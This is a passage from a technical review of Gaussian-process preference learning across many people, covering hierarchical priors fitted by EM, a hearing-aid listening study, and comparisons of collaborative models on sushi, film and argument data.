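For two new items far from the data, such as 5 and 10, both models predict a 50% chance of either answer. Under the dual, this is because the person is almost certainly indifferent, whereas under the Gaussian process the person may have a strong preference in either direction. If someone asked the question twice, the chance of getting the same answer both times, with √2 σ = 1, would be 73% under the Gaussian process and 50% under the dual. A program that used the dual to choose its questions would therefore have no reason to ask about such items.

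In an earlier conference version of the work, *Multi-Task Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes use the same formula for unseen items and call it a consequence of the representer theorem. The theorem justifies the formula for the best estimate, but not the use of the spread of α as the uncertainty about a new item's utility.

### Restoring the missing variance

Statisticians had already encountered this problem in methods for speeding up Gaussian processes. The subset-of-regressors approximation (Silverman, 1985) places bumps at a limited number of inducing points and gives their weights a Gaussian prior with covariance K⁻¹, where K is the kernel matrix of those points. If the inducing points are the data items, this is exactly the dual with Σ_α = K⁻¹. *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression* (Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen, 2005)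 shows that the approximation is equivalent to exact inference with a different kernel, k_xᵀK⁻¹k_x'. A prior with this kernel can produce at most as many linearly independent functions as there are inducing points. With enough data, very few functions remain plausible, and the predictions become overconfident.

The standard correction adds the variance of r(x) back when predicting. If C is the posterior covariance of the weights, the corrected variance of a new item's utility is

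k_xᵀCk_x + k(x, x) − k_xᵀK⁻¹k_x

The correction leaves the expected utility unchanged. Comparing two new items a and b also requires adding the matching term, k(a, b) − k_aᵀK⁻¹k_b, to the covariance of their utilities. When there are fewer inducing points than data items, the result is still an approximation. In the dual, every data item has its own kernel centered on it, so the correction recovers the Gaussian process exactly when Σ_α = K⁻¹. If Σ_α comes from other people's answers instead, the correction assumes that r(x) still follows the original kernel.

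Another remedy is to add a bump at the new item. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela (2005), in *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*, tried this on the relevance vector machine, a related model that gives each bump an independent weight and removes most of the bumps during training. They explain why it helps by comparing the model with a Gaussian process. If bumps cover the whole feature space ever more densely, and the variance of each weight shrinks in proportion, their sum becomes a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel. The Gaussian process therefore has a bump everywhere, including at the new item.

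They tested the idea by predicting Boston house prices from 13 features. The original machine kept an average of 27 bumps from about 455 training examples. Adding the extra bump hardly changed the squared error (0.138 to 0.135), but it significantly improved a loss that penalises misplaced confidence (0.469 to 0.408). A full Gaussian process did much better on both, with a squared error of 0.092 and a loss of 0.219. The machine had removed too many bumps, and adding one at prediction time could only partly make up for that. The extra bump also makes each prediction slower, because fitting it requires all the training data.

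Yu and colleagues proposed a different correction. After learning from m people, they average the learned kernel and the original one with weights m and τ respectively, where the modeller chooses the constant τ. They describe this mixture as rather empirical. With τ = 1 and 31 people, the prior variance at position 5 would be 1/32 ≈ 0.03, still far below 1. It would shrink further as more people took part, even if none of them answered a question about an item near 5. Adding back the full variance of r(x) avoids this.

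No correction is needed if all the items are known in advance, because they can all be data items from the start. Birlutiu and colleagues assume such a fixed set, as in market research where every consumer answers the same questions. Including every setting would be impractical for the five-band hearing aid, which has too many.

### Feature weights and dual weights

With a linear kernel, k(x, x') = xᵀx', the dual is a linear utility in another form:

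u(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢᵀx = wᵀx, with w = Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢ

The linear utility has one weight per feature and the dual has one per data item, so the dual has fewer weights when features outnumber items. For Chu and Ghahramani's 201 medical documents, each described by 576 word frequencies, the covariance matrix of a shared prior has 20,301 distinct entries for the dual weights, compared with 166,176 for the feature weights. Yu and colleagues estimate that each round of fitting takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights, so the dual would be about 24 times as fast for these documents. For a hearing aid with five gains and 100 settings in the data, the linear utility has only five weights, compared with 100 for the dual. The dual is still useful there because a squared-exponential kernel lets utility rise and then fall as a gain increases.

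The linear case has the same problem with new items. If a word appears in none of the 201 documents, its entry in w = Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢ is zero. The word then has no effect on the utility computed from the dual, whereas a model with a prior on w would leave the word's weight uncertain.

A feature weight is easy to interpret. It is the change in utility when one feature increases by one unit, and it applies to every item. A dual weight is the height of one bump, which is different from the utility of the item at its centre. With data items at 0 and 1 again, these utilities require the following weights:

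| u(0) | u(1) | Weight of item 0 | Weight of item 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.58 | −0.96 |

In the second row, item 1 has a weight of zero because the bump at item 0 already gives it the right utility. In the third row, item 1 needs a negative weight to cancel the effect of that bump.

At the peak of the posterior, the weights also have a direct link to the answers. Birlutiu and colleagues use the logistic formula, under which each answer adds 1 − p to the winner's weight and subtracts 1 − p from the loser's, where p is the fitted probability of that answer. If the prior mean is zero and Σ_α = K⁻¹, adding up these contributions gives

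αᵢ = (number of times item i won) − (number of wins expected under the fitted model)

For example, after the single answer 1 ≻ 0, the fitted probability of that answer is 0.58. Item 1 has one win against an expected 0.58, so its weight is 0.42, and item 0 has a weight of −0.42. An item with a large positive weight has won more often than its fitted utility predicts. This supports Birlutiu and colleagues' suggestion that the weights can help detect outliers. The exact formula no longer holds when Σ_α comes from other people's answers, because a surprising answer about one item can then also change the weights of other items.

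Two people's dual weights are comparable only if their models use the same kernel and the same list of data items. The list must therefore include every item that anyone compared, so a listener who compared 20 of 100 settings still has 100 weights. Her answers contain no direct information about the other 80 settings, so her estimates for them depend heavily on the prior.

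## Learning a shared prior from many people

To make use of earlier patients' answers, Birlutiu and colleagues assume that every person's weights α in the dual representation come from the same Gaussian distribution. They estimate its mean and covariance from everyone's data and use the resulting hierarchical prior as the starting point for a new person's model. Researchers call this approach multi-task learning, where each task is learning one person's utility function.

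### The hierarchical model

The model describes how the answers of M people could arise:

1. A covariance matrix Σ_α comes from an inverse-Wishart distribution, which is a probability distribution over covariance matrices. A mean vector μ_α then comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ_α/π.
2. Each person j has a weight vector αⱼ, which comes from a Gaussian with mean μ_α and covariance Σ_α.
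3. Person j's utility function is the weighted sum of kernels with weights αⱼ, and their answers follow the logistic formula.

The distribution in the first step is a normal-inverse-Wishart hyperprior. A hyperprior is a prior on the parameters of another prior. The parameter π controls how strongly the hyperprior pulls the mean towards zero, and τ controls how strongly it pulls the covariance towards a base matrix Σ₀. Both work like counts of imaginary people added to the data.

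This structure comes from the 2005 regression model of Yu and colleagues, in which the data are numbers with Gaussian noise. They proved that a hyperprior on the weights with base matrix K⁻¹ is equivalent to a hyperprior on the function values with base matrix K, the original kernel matrix. Birlutiu and colleagues extended the model to preference comparisons, which make each person's posterior non-Gaussian.

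Birlutiu and colleagues use different base matrices in their two papers. In the conference version, they set Σ₀ = K⁻¹, so the prior stays close to the original Gaussian process when there is little data. In the journal version, they set Σ₀ to the identity matrix, which means independent weights with variance 1. Independent weights make the utilities of similar items more alike, as in the earlier example with two data items, so this version starts from smoother utility functions.

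### What the mean and the covariance contribute

The learned mean captures what people have in common. Suppose that, among earlier listeners, the utility difference between settings a and b has mean 1 and variance 0.5. If √2 σ = 1, the probit formula gives a probability of Φ(1/√1.5) ≈ 0.79 that a new listener prefers a before she has answered anything, compared with 0.50 under a prior with mean zero.

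The covariance captures which preferences tend to occur together. Suppose listeners answer two questions about different kinds of distortion, and they disagree so much that both utility differences have mean zero and variance 1. If the two differences have a correlation of 0.8 among earlier listeners, a new listener's answer to the first question raises the probability of the corresponding answer to the second from 0.50 to 0.63. If the correlation is −0.8, the same answer lowers that probability to 0.37. An ordinary kernel can't represent such a link unless the items' features already reflect it.

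The shared covariance can be useful without the shared mean. Yu and colleagues tested their regression model on news articles, where each task was to decide which articles belonged to one category. They set π to a large value, which kept the shared mean at zero. They measured the probability that an article in the category scores higher than one outside it. Among articles that already had a label for at least one category, this probability was 0.83 for the shared model and 0.77 for a linear model that learned each category separately. Among all articles, it was 0.77 for the shared model and 0.76 for the linear model.

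### Estimating the prior with the EM algorithm

The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between estimating the prior and estimating each person's weights, because each would be easy to estimate if the other were known.

The **E-step** takes the current μ_α and Σ_α as the prior for each person j and approximates the posterior over that person's weights by a Gaussian with mean α̂ⱼ and covariance Cⱼ. Birlutiu and colleagues describe two ways to do this, the Laplace approximation and expectation propagation.

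**M-step.** Update the shared prior from these results:

μ_α = (1/(π + M)) Σⱼ α̂ⱼ

Σ_α = (1/(τ + M)) [ Σ₀ + π μ_α μ_αᵀ + Σⱼ Cⱼ + Σⱼ (α̂ⱼ − μ_α)(α̂ⱼ − μ_α)ᵀ ]

The new mean is an average of the individual means, computed as if there were π extra people whose weights are all zero. In the covariance, the term with Cⱼ adds up the uncertainty about each person, and the last term adds up the differences between people's estimates. Both terms are needed because the E-step pulls uncertain estimates towards the shared mean, so the estimates differ less than the people do.

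For example, suppose there is only one weight. Three people have posterior means 1, 2 and 3, each with variance 0.5, and the settings are π = 0, τ = 1 and Σ₀ = 1. The new mean is 6/3 = 2. The within-person variances add up to 1.5 and the squared differences from the mean to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so the new variance is

(1 + 0 + 1.5 + 2)/4 = 1.125

Suppose that these means and variances came from the three people's answers alone, and that the answers act like Gaussian measurements. In the next E-step, the prior with mean 2 and variance 1.125 moves the outer two means from 1 and 3 to 1.31 and 2.69, and lowers each person's variance to 0.35. The M-step then gives a prior variance of 0.75. The next two rounds give 0.65 and 0.62, and the prior variance settles at about 0.605. The outer two means end up at 1.45 and 2.55.

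With exact posteriors, the likelihood of all the answers multiplied by the hyperprior never decreases from one round of EM to the next. The algorithm therefore converges to a local maximum, which may not be the highest one. Because the E-step uses Gaussian approximations, this guarantee is only approximate.

Yu and colleagues' formula has τΣ₀ in place of Σ₀. The two formulas agree when τ = 1, the value Birlutiu and colleagues used. For any other τ, they treat a combination of weights differently when nobody's answers contain any information about it. Repeated updates take its variance to the value in Σ₀ under Yu and colleagues' formula, and to that value divided by τ under the other. With τ = 10, the second formula would reduce the variance to a tenth of its value in Σ₀ without any evidence from the answers.

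With many weights, some variances can also grow without limit. The journal version therefore adds a small constant b to the diagonal of Σ_α⁻¹ after each update, which turns a variance λ into λ/(1 + bλ). With b = 0.01, a variance of 1 hardly changes, but no variance can exceed 100.

### The listening study

Birlutiu and colleagues tested the method on sound-quality judgments from 14 people with normal hearing and 18 with hearing loss. Each person made 576 comparisons between versions of a spoken sentence, each with one of three distortions: added noise, peak clipping (which cuts off the loudest parts) or centre clipping (which removes the quietest parts). Each distortion had eight levels, making 24 conditions. Since 576 = 24 × 24, each listener probably heard every pair of conditions in both orders, as well as each condition paired with itself.

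The researchers treated the two groups as separate data sets. They left out one listener at a time and used EM to learn a prior from the rest of the group, with π = 0 and τ = 1. They then trained two models on the left-out listener's answers, one starting from the learned prior and the other from a flat prior, which contains no information about the listener's preferences. They tested both models with ten-fold cross-validation on those answers and averaged the results within each group. They repeated the study with a linear kernel and a squared-exponential one.

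The learned prior gave better predictions in both groups, especially when a listener had answered few questions. As a listener answered more questions, the two models disagreed less often. Birlutiu and colleagues call the early advantage significant but don't report a statistical test.

Their plots need some care, because they don't show accuracy. One set of plots gives the percentage of predictions on which the two models disagree. The other gives the percentage of these disagreements in which the hierarchical model was right. When two models disagree about a comparison, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on a fraction d of the predictions and the hierarchical model is right on a fraction h of those, its accuracy is higher by

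d × h − d × (1 − h) = d(2h − 1)

If the models disagree on 10% of predictions and the hierarchical model is right on 70% of these, its accuracy is 0.10 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 4 percentage points higher. If they disagree on only 2% and it is right on 60% of these, the gain is 0.4 points. The axes of the plots end at 15% for disagreement and 80% for correct predictions, so the largest gain they can show is 9 points.

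In later experiments on the same data, the researchers measured accuracy directly. They learned the prior from 20 randomly chosen answers by each of the other 31 listeners. This prior predicted almost 70% of the new listener's choices before she had answered anything, compared with 50% for guessing. Perfect accuracy was impossible because some pairs sounded the same to listeners, who then answered almost at random.

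This data set suits the method, since most people prefer less distortion. The shared prior may have learned little more than this common preference. Predicting which of two good hearing-aid settings a patient likes would be a harder test, because patients' preferences are more likely to differ there.

*Predicting preference judgments of individual normal and hearing-impaired listeners with Gaussian processes* (Groot, Heskes and colleagues, 2011) analysed the same listeners' judgments and found that fitting the model to the individual significantly improved predictions for people with hearing loss. Unlike the listeners with normal hearing, they also had significantly nonlinear preferences between peak-clipped sentences. This supports learning a separate prior for each group. It also suggests that a patient's own answers remain important even when the clinic has plenty of data from other patients.

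### Documents and films

In experiments published in 2013, the same researchers compared the hierarchical model with Chu and Ghahramani's single-person Gaussian process. They used 138 medical documents from Letor, a collection of data sets for research on search engines. Experts had graded 24 of the documents as definitely relevant to one query, 26 as partially relevant and 88 as not relevant. The researchers simulated 50 people, each of whose utility for a document was the expert grade plus a personal term. This term depended on the document's features and was too small to reverse the order of two documents with different grades.

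The hierarchical model, with a prior learned from 20 answers by each of the other people, was more accurate than the single-person model. The advantage was largest when the new person had answered few questions. The way the researchers built the data made some advantage almost certain, because all 50 people have the same preference whenever two documents have different grades, which is the case for 5,024 of the 9,453 possible pairs (53%). The experiment therefore shows that the method can find a shared ranking when there is one, but gives no evidence about how much real people agree.

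In *Collaborative Ordinal Regression*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2006) placed the same kind of shared prior on real people's utilities for films and estimated it from film ratings with almost the same update formulas. They learned priors from 50 to 200 users, with 100 ratings from each, and used them to predict other users' ratings. The learned priors greatly improved these predictions, and priors from more users worked better.

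How much sharing helps also depends on the quality of the individual model. In another test, the film researchers modelled 100 users together, using ten ratings from each to predict their other ratings. For a model that treats stars as ordinary numbers, sharing reduced the average error from 1.13 stars to 0.88. For a model designed for ordered categories, the error was 0.93 with or without sharing. The shared prior may therefore have partly compensated for a poor individual model. The test on new users used only the model that treats stars as numbers, so the improvement there may have the same explanation.

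### A common list of items

Birlutiu and colleagues assume a fixed list of items. People don't all have to compare the same pairs from it, but some overlap is essential. If half the patients judge only noise settings and the other half judge only clipping settings, no one's answers show whether people who tolerate noise also tolerate clipping. The estimated covariance between the two kinds of settings then comes from the hyperprior.

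New items are also a problem, because the dual representation understates the uncertainty about them. If a manufacturer adds a setting, the clinic could add it to the list and run EM again, but its weight depends heavily on the hyperprior until patients have judged it.

Longer lists also take more computation, because each round of EM takes time proportional to Mn³ for M people and n items. This is about 430,000 operations for 31 listeners and 24 conditions, and 10¹³ for 10,000 people and 1,000 items. Peters, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2018), in *A scalable preference model for autonomous decision-making*, argue that the most accurate nonparametric methods become impractical with large numbers of users, and propose a model with more structure.

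### Many parameters and few people

A covariance matrix for n weights has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries. The 24 listening conditions give 300 entries, which the researchers estimated from 13 people with normal hearing or 17 with hearing loss. The 138 documents give 9,591 entries, estimated from 980 answers.

There are 24 weights, but the estimates for 13 people can differ from their average in at most 12 independent directions. In the other directions, the learned covariance comes entirely from the base matrix and the remaining uncertainty about each person. A linear kernel reduces this problem when a few features describe each sound, because the utility then depends on only a few combinations of the weights, however many conditions there are.

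The example with one weight shows how strongly the hyperprior can affect the result. The three people's separate estimates, 1, 2 and 3, have a variance of 0.67. Since each estimate has an error variance of 0.5, most of this spread could be error. Without the hyperprior, EM would attribute only 0.17 to real differences between people. The hyperprior raises this to 0.61. The table shows what happens with more people if their estimates are spread out to the same degree:

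| Number of people | Prior variance without the hyperprior | Prior variance with the hyperprior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 300 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Even with 30 people, the hyperprior nearly doubles the estimate, but leaving it out would be risky. If the three estimates were 1.5, 2 and 2.5, their variance would be 0.17, less than the error variance. EM without a hyperprior would then reduce the prior variance to zero. The model would treat everyone as identical, and a new patient's answers would have no effect.

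EM also produces a single estimate of the shared mean and covariance, and the new person's model treats this estimate as exact. With three people, the shared mean could easily be wrong by 0.5, but the prior for the fourth person does not include this uncertainty. A fully Bayesian treatment would average over plausible values of the mean and covariance, but this takes more computation.

### One Gaussian for everybody

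A Gaussian has a single peak, so the model assumes that most people are near the average. Suppose instead that listeners fall into two equal groups, and the utility difference between settings a and b is 2 for one group and −2 for the other. The best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 4, so its peak is at indifference between a and b, a preference that no listener has.

This does no harm before a new listener has answered, because the probability that she prefers a is one half either way. If √2 σ = 1 and her first answer is a ≻ b, she almost certainly belongs to the first camp, and the probability that she would repeat the answer is 0.96, compared with only 0.80 under the Gaussian prior. The model can still learn her preference, but it needs more answers than a model with two groups would.

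Birlutiu and colleagues divided their listeners into two groups by hand, and suggest that a program could find such groups. Peters and Ketter (2013), in *Towards autonomous decision-making*, developed a model that does this. It has a utility function for each group, and each person's utility is the group's function plus an individual deviation. They asked 80 American adults to each make ten choices between electricity tariffs, and analysed the choices of the 58 who passed their attention checks and took at least three minutes.

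The group model was about as accurate as a single Gaussian process for everyone when there were very few choices per person, and significantly more accurate from about three or four. Separate Gaussian processes for each person did worse than guessing with fewer than three choices. These results show that people differed and that sharing information helped.

These results are weaker evidence for distinct groups. The model was equally accurate with two groups and with five, so its advantage may have come mainly from the individual deviations. Peters and Ketter also did not compare it with a hierarchical Gaussian prior, which allows for individual differences without groups.

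Hearing tests provide clearer evidence, though they measure hearing loss rather than preferences. Cox and de Vries, in *A Gaussian process mixture prior for hearing loss modeling*, fitted a mixture of Gaussian processes to the records of about 85,000 people. The mixture predicted hearing loss better than a single optimised Gaussian process. If patterns of hearing loss affect which settings people like, a single Gaussian may also describe their preferences poorly. However, few clinics have preference data from enough patients to fit a mixture.

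### The pull on atypical people

A shared prior pulls everyone's estimates towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. This helps typical people and can mislead the model about unusual ones. In the example with one weight, the learned prior has mean 2 and variance 0.605. Suppose that two new people arrive, one with a true weight of 2 and the other with a true weight of −1. To keep the calculation simple, treat each answer as a measurement of the weight with variance 5, and suppose that the measurements average out to the true value. The table compares the estimates under the learned prior with those under a general prior that has mean 0 and variance 1:

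| Answers | Typical person (2), learned prior | Typical person (2), general prior | Atypical person (−1), learned prior | Atypical person (−1), general prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 1.68 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.36 | −0.67 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.90 | −0.77 | −0.95 |

The learned prior is correct from the start for the typical person, but the atypical person's estimate has the wrong sign until the 17th answer. Even after 100 answers, that estimate is further from the truth than it would be under the general prior. The learned prior pulls the estimate more strongly when earlier people were more alike, because its variance is then smaller.

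Birlutiu and colleagues averaged their results within each group of listeners, so a large improvement for most people could hide worse predictions for a few. Reporting the change in accuracy for each listener would show whether predictions got worse for anyone. This matters in a clinic, where the standard prescription may already serve an unusual patient badly.

A program can look for such people by comparing how well the two priors predicted their answers. After ten answers, the atypical person's answers are about 36 times as probable under the general prior as under the learned one. If one person in 20 is atypical in this way, the odds are then about two to one that she is one of them. After a single answer the ratio is only 2, so the odds are still about ten to one against. The program would therefore be unlikely to recognise her early on, when the shared prior most influences its recommendations.

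## Other ways to share information between people

The shared Gaussian prior in the previous section requires a fixed list of items and a separate covariance estimate for every pair. Other models reduce the number of parameters by making a more specific assumption about what people have in common. They may assume that similar people like similar things, that everyone's taste is a mix of a few basic tastes, that individuals vary around a consensus, or that people fall into types. In the formulas below, uⱼ(x) is the utility of item x for person j.

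### One Gaussian process for people and items

Bonilla, Guo and Sanner (2010), in *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation*, describe each person by a feature vector p, which might include age and region. They put a single Gaussian process on person features and item features together. Its covariance is a product of two kernels:

Cov(uⱼ(x), uₗ(x')) = k_people(pⱼ, pₗ) × k_items(x, x')

Two utilities are closely related only if both the people and the items are similar. Suppose the utility difference between items a and b has variance 1 for everyone, √2 σ = 1, and one person has said a ≻ b. By Sheppard's formula, she would repeat this answer with probability 0.67. Another person would give the same answer with probability 0.63 if the person kernel between the two people is 0.8, and 0.53 if it is 0.2. The model can therefore predict a new person's preferences from her features before she has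 answered anything.

Bonilla and colleagues fitted the model with the Laplace approximation and chose a length-scale for each feature by maximizing the evidence. They tested it on data from 5,000 people in Japan who had each ranked ten types of sushi. They trained the model on 50 people at a time, then used it to choose questions for new people and recommend a sushi after each answer. Its recommendations were better than those of two methods that didn't use other people's answers, even after a few questions. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the person features, because the methods also had different rules for choosing questions, and at least one of the other two didn't use similarities between items.

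*Scalable Collaborative Bayesian Preference Learning* (Khan, Ko and Seeger, 2014) made a closer comparison using three answers from each of 200 people in the same survey. It measured the log-loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, which is 1 for coin flips and 0 for perfect predictions. A Gaussian process on sushi features alone had a log-loss of 0.910, and adding the person features reduced it only to 0.897.

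Without person features, there are two ways to use the product kernel, and both are poor. Giving everyone the same features makes the person kernel 1 for every pair of people, so the model treats the whole population as one person. Setting the kernel to zero between different people makes their utility functions independent, so one person's answers don't help predict another's. Uninformative features cause a similar problem. The fitted length-scales can move the model towards either extreme, but neither describes people who agree on many things and differ on others for reasons the features don't capture.

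The model also assumes that two people with identical features have identical utility functions. If one of them says a ≻ b ten times and the other says b ≻ a ten times, the model predicts a 50% chance of each answer for both people. Adding a term to the person kernel that is positive only when both inputs are the same person would allow for individual differences.

### A mix of a few shared functions

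Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning*, wanted a model that could use person features but did not depend on them. They write the strength of person j's preference for a over b as a weighted sum of D functions that everyone shares:

qⱼ(a, b) = wⱼ₁h₁(a, b) + … + wⱼ_D h_D(a, b)

Each shared function has a Gaussian process prior with the preference kernel, so it is a difference between two values of an underlying utility function v_d. The formula is therefore equivalent to

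uⱼ(x) = wⱼ₁v₁(x) + … + wⱼ_D v_D(x)

For a hearing aid, v₁ might be high for settings that make speech clear and v₂ for settings that keep loud sounds comfortable. A listener with weights 1 and 0.2 cares mostly about clarity. A negative weight reverses that function's ranking of settings. If features describing each person are available, the weights have a Gaussian process prior over those features. Otherwise, each weight has an independent standard Gaussian prior.

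Without person features, the utilities of two different people have zero covariance under this prior, but one person's comparisons can still help predict another's preferences. The utilities involve products of Gaussian variables, which are not Gaussian, so zero covariance does not make them independent as it would in a Gaussian process. If most people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d, the model learns shared functions that have this pattern.

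Suppose there is one shared function and earlier answers have established that h(a, b) = h(c, d) = 2. Without person features, a new person's weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the model gives her a 50% chance of preferring a to b, however strongly earlier people agreed. Once she says a ≻ b, the probability that she prefers c to d rises to 80%.

The unknowns are everyone's weights, the values of the shared functions for each compared pair, and each person's preference strengths. Houlsby and colleagues approximate the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each of these numbers. They use expectation propagation for the factors that come from the answers and the priors. Expectation propagation performs poorly on the factor that links preference strengths to products of weights and function values, so they use a variational update for that factor.

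A likely reason is that flipping the sign of a shared function and of everyone's weight on it doesn't change any predictions. The posterior therefore has mirror-image peaks, and an approximation that matched its mean would be centered at zero, halfway between them. The variational update tends to settle on one peak. More general rotations of the functions also don't change the predictions, so an individual function need not correspond to a real taste, such as one for clarity.

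Houlsby and colleagues compared this model with the methods of Birlutiu and Bonilla on five data sets, using 100 people and 15 to 30 training pairs per person. They used 20 shared functions and averaged the results over 25 random splits. Each cell below gives the percentage of wrong predictions and the training time in seconds.

| Data set | Shared functions, with person features | Shared functions, without | Birlutiu | Bonilla | Separate models |
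|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 16.2% (8 s) | 18.0% (9 s) | 17.5% (23 s) | 15.7% (312 s) | 22.6% (1 s) |
| Sushi | 17.1% (6 s) | 16.3% (4 s) | 16.0% (20 s) | 26.6% (215 s) | 18.7% (1 s) |
| Films | 18.2% (5 s) | 16.6% (4 s) | 16.8% (19 s) | 30.2% (69 s) | 21.7% (1 s) |
| UK election | 19.9% (13 s) | 12.3% (12 s) | 7.7% (21 s) | 40.1% (120 s) | 30.0% (1 s) |
| Heavy metals | 15.9% (4 s) | 15.3% (2 s) | 15.3% (15 s) | 25.4% (89 s) | 18.1% (1 s) |

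Person features helped only on the synthetic data, which Houlsby and colleagues had generated from their own model. On the other four data sets, Bonilla's method made more errors than a separate model for each person. The researchers conclude that people with similar features did not have similar preferences in these data.

The shared functions were about as accurate as Birlutiu's full covariance matrix on most of the data and took less time. They were less accurate on the election data, which are vote counts for political parties in 2010. This may be because some parties did much better than others nationally, which Birlutiu's shared mean can capture directly. The shared functions have no such mean.

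The heavy-metal data are measured concentrations from the Swiss Jura, so only the sushi and film data reflect individual tastes. Houlsby and colleagues reimplemented both rival methods with the preference kernel and expectation propagation. This made the models easier to compare, but the times are not those of the original programs. The times for Bonilla's method exclude the tuning of its kernel.

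The larger advantage of shared functions is that they scale better. Bonilla's method takes time proportional to the cube of the total number of answers, so doubling the number of people makes it about eight times as slow. With person features, an exact implementation of the shared functions takes time proportional to D(M³ + P³) for M people and P distinct pairs. Inducing points make this linear in both M and P.

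### Item factors with a personal Gaussian process

Online shops and film services have far more people and items than a listening study. They often use matrix factorisation, which gives each person and each item a short list of numbers and multiplies the lists to estimate how much the person likes the item. Khan and colleagues combine this with a Gaussian process:

uⱼ(xᵢ) = μᵢ + vᵢᵀwⱼ + sⱼ(xᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the average appeal of item i, and the vectors vᵢ and wⱼ each contain D numbers. The product vᵢᵀwⱼ is called bilinear because it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. The last term, sⱼ, is a Gaussian process over the item features, with a separate one for each person. It lets a person's answer about one item inform predictions about similar items, even if the common factors don't link them.

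The weights wⱼ have a standard Gaussian prior, so each person's utilities are jointly Gaussian with mean μ and covariance

Σ = VVᵀ + s²K

where the rows of V are the item vectors and s² is the variance of the personal term. This is a shared Gaussian prior with a restricted covariance matrix. For 1,500 films and vectors of length 30, V contains 45,000 numbers, whereas an unrestricted covariance matrix has about 1.1 million distinct entries.

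Khan and colleagues estimate μ, V and s² with the EM algorithm. The E-step runs expectation propagation separately for each person, so many processors can share the work. The time for each person grows with the cube of the number of answers they gave. The M-step updates V from the D strongest patterns of variation and assigns the remaining variation to the personal term. In the film example, standard EM for matrix factorisation would have to solve a system of 45,000 equations to estimate V.

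On the sushi data with three answers per person, the combined model had a log-loss of 0.798, compared with 0.875 for separate Gaussian processes. Both used expectation propagation. The improvement came mainly from the bilinear term. With a cruder approximation, matrix factorisation alone had a log-loss of 0.856, and adding the personal Gaussian processes reduced it only to 0.854. These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the kernel settings that gave the lowest loss on the test data.

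The personal term helped more with 5,000 people and 100 types of sushi. It lowered the log-loss from 0.730 to 0.690 with vectors of length 10, but only from 0.720 to 0.710 with vectors of length 30.

The largest experiment used film ratings from about 45,600 people. Khan and colleagues turned each person's ratings into comparisons in which a film with five stars beat a film with one star. This gave 18.5 million pairs, from which the program drew a limited random sample for each person in every round. One round on three million pairs took about an hour on four processor cores and ten minutes on 32. The model had a log-loss of 0.390, compared with 0.576 for a method that used no film features and had not converged. On a data set with 4,600 people, where the results were more comparable, the gap was much smaller, with log-losses of 0.368 and 0.375. Choices between five-star and one-star films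 are also easier to predict than choices between two films that a person likes.

In a simulation, a film fan repeatedly chose comedies over other genres. The model's probability that the fan would choose comedies again rose to nearly one. Its probability that the fan preferred drama to action stayed near one half, because the fan's choices gave no information about that preference.

New films are harder to handle than new people. For a new person, the model starts with the average film utilities and the learned covariance. A film that appears in nobody's data has no estimated average or vector, so the model has to rely on the personal Gaussian process.

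### A consensus with individual deviations

Some applications need to know what a group thinks as well as what each member thinks. Researchers might ask crowd workers which of two arguments is more convincing, in order to rank all the arguments. If people who already agree with an argument make most of the judgments about it, a simple average overstates its general appeal. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, address this by adding a consensus utility t to the mix of shared functions:

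uⱼ(x) = t(x) + Σ_c w_c(pⱼ) v_c(x)

The consensus, the shared functions v_c and the weight functions w_c all have Gaussian process priors. The sum over c represents how person j departs from the consensus, so the model can allow for each person's taste when it estimates t. The consensus also provides sensible predictions of a new person's preferences before she has answered anything. Each function has its own scale, which shrinks towards zero if that function isn't needed to explain the data, so the modeller can start with more functions than necessary.

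To fit the model, Simpson and Gurevych replace each probit factor with a Gaussian approximation. They use stochastic variational inference, which works on small random batches of answers, with inducing points for both the items and the people. The time and memory for one update depend on the batch size and the number of inducing points, but not on the size of the data set. *On Sparse Multi-Task Gaussian Process Priors for Music Preference Learning* (2011) had already used inducing points in a multi-person model, in a preliminary simulation with music preferences.

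Simpson and Gurevych tested their model on three samples from the sushi data. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions without person features, averaged over 25 repetitions.

| Model | 100 people, 5 answers each | 100 people, 20 answers each | 5,000 people, 10 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus and shared functions | 70 | 85 | 78 |
| The same without the consensus | 68 | 84 | 76 |
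| Houlsby and colleagues | 69 | 84 | 76 |
| Khan and colleagues | 70 | 72 | 73 |
| A separate Gaussian process per person | 67 | 83 | 75 |
| One Gaussian process for everyone | 65 | 65 | 65 |

The first two samples covered ten types of sushi and the third covered 100. Sharing information improved accuracy by only two or three percentage points over separate models, but it improved the predicted probabilities more. With 5,000 people, cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, fell from 0.60 with separate models to 0.50 with sharing. Adding person features such as age and region raised the crowd model's accuracy from 70% to 71% in the smallest sample and lowered it by one or two points in the others.

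Training on the largest sample took about 30 minutes on a 12-core server, roughly as long as for separate models or the model of Houlsby and colleagues. The single Gaussian process for everyone took one minute.

In the argument data, each training set contained about 16,400 comparisons by 1,442 workers, or about 11 per worker. The data included 1,052 arguments, each described by 32,310 text features, but no information about the workers. The researchers tested the models on arguments that were not in the training data.

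The crowd model predicted the consensus correctly for 79% of pairs, compared with 77% for one Gaussian process trained on everyone's answers and 75% for a method that treated disagreement as errors by less accurate workers. For individual workers' answers, the three methods were correct 72%, 71% and 69% of the time, respectively. The crowd model also ranked the arguments significantly better, but its probabilities for individual answers were slightly worse than those of the single Gaussian process.

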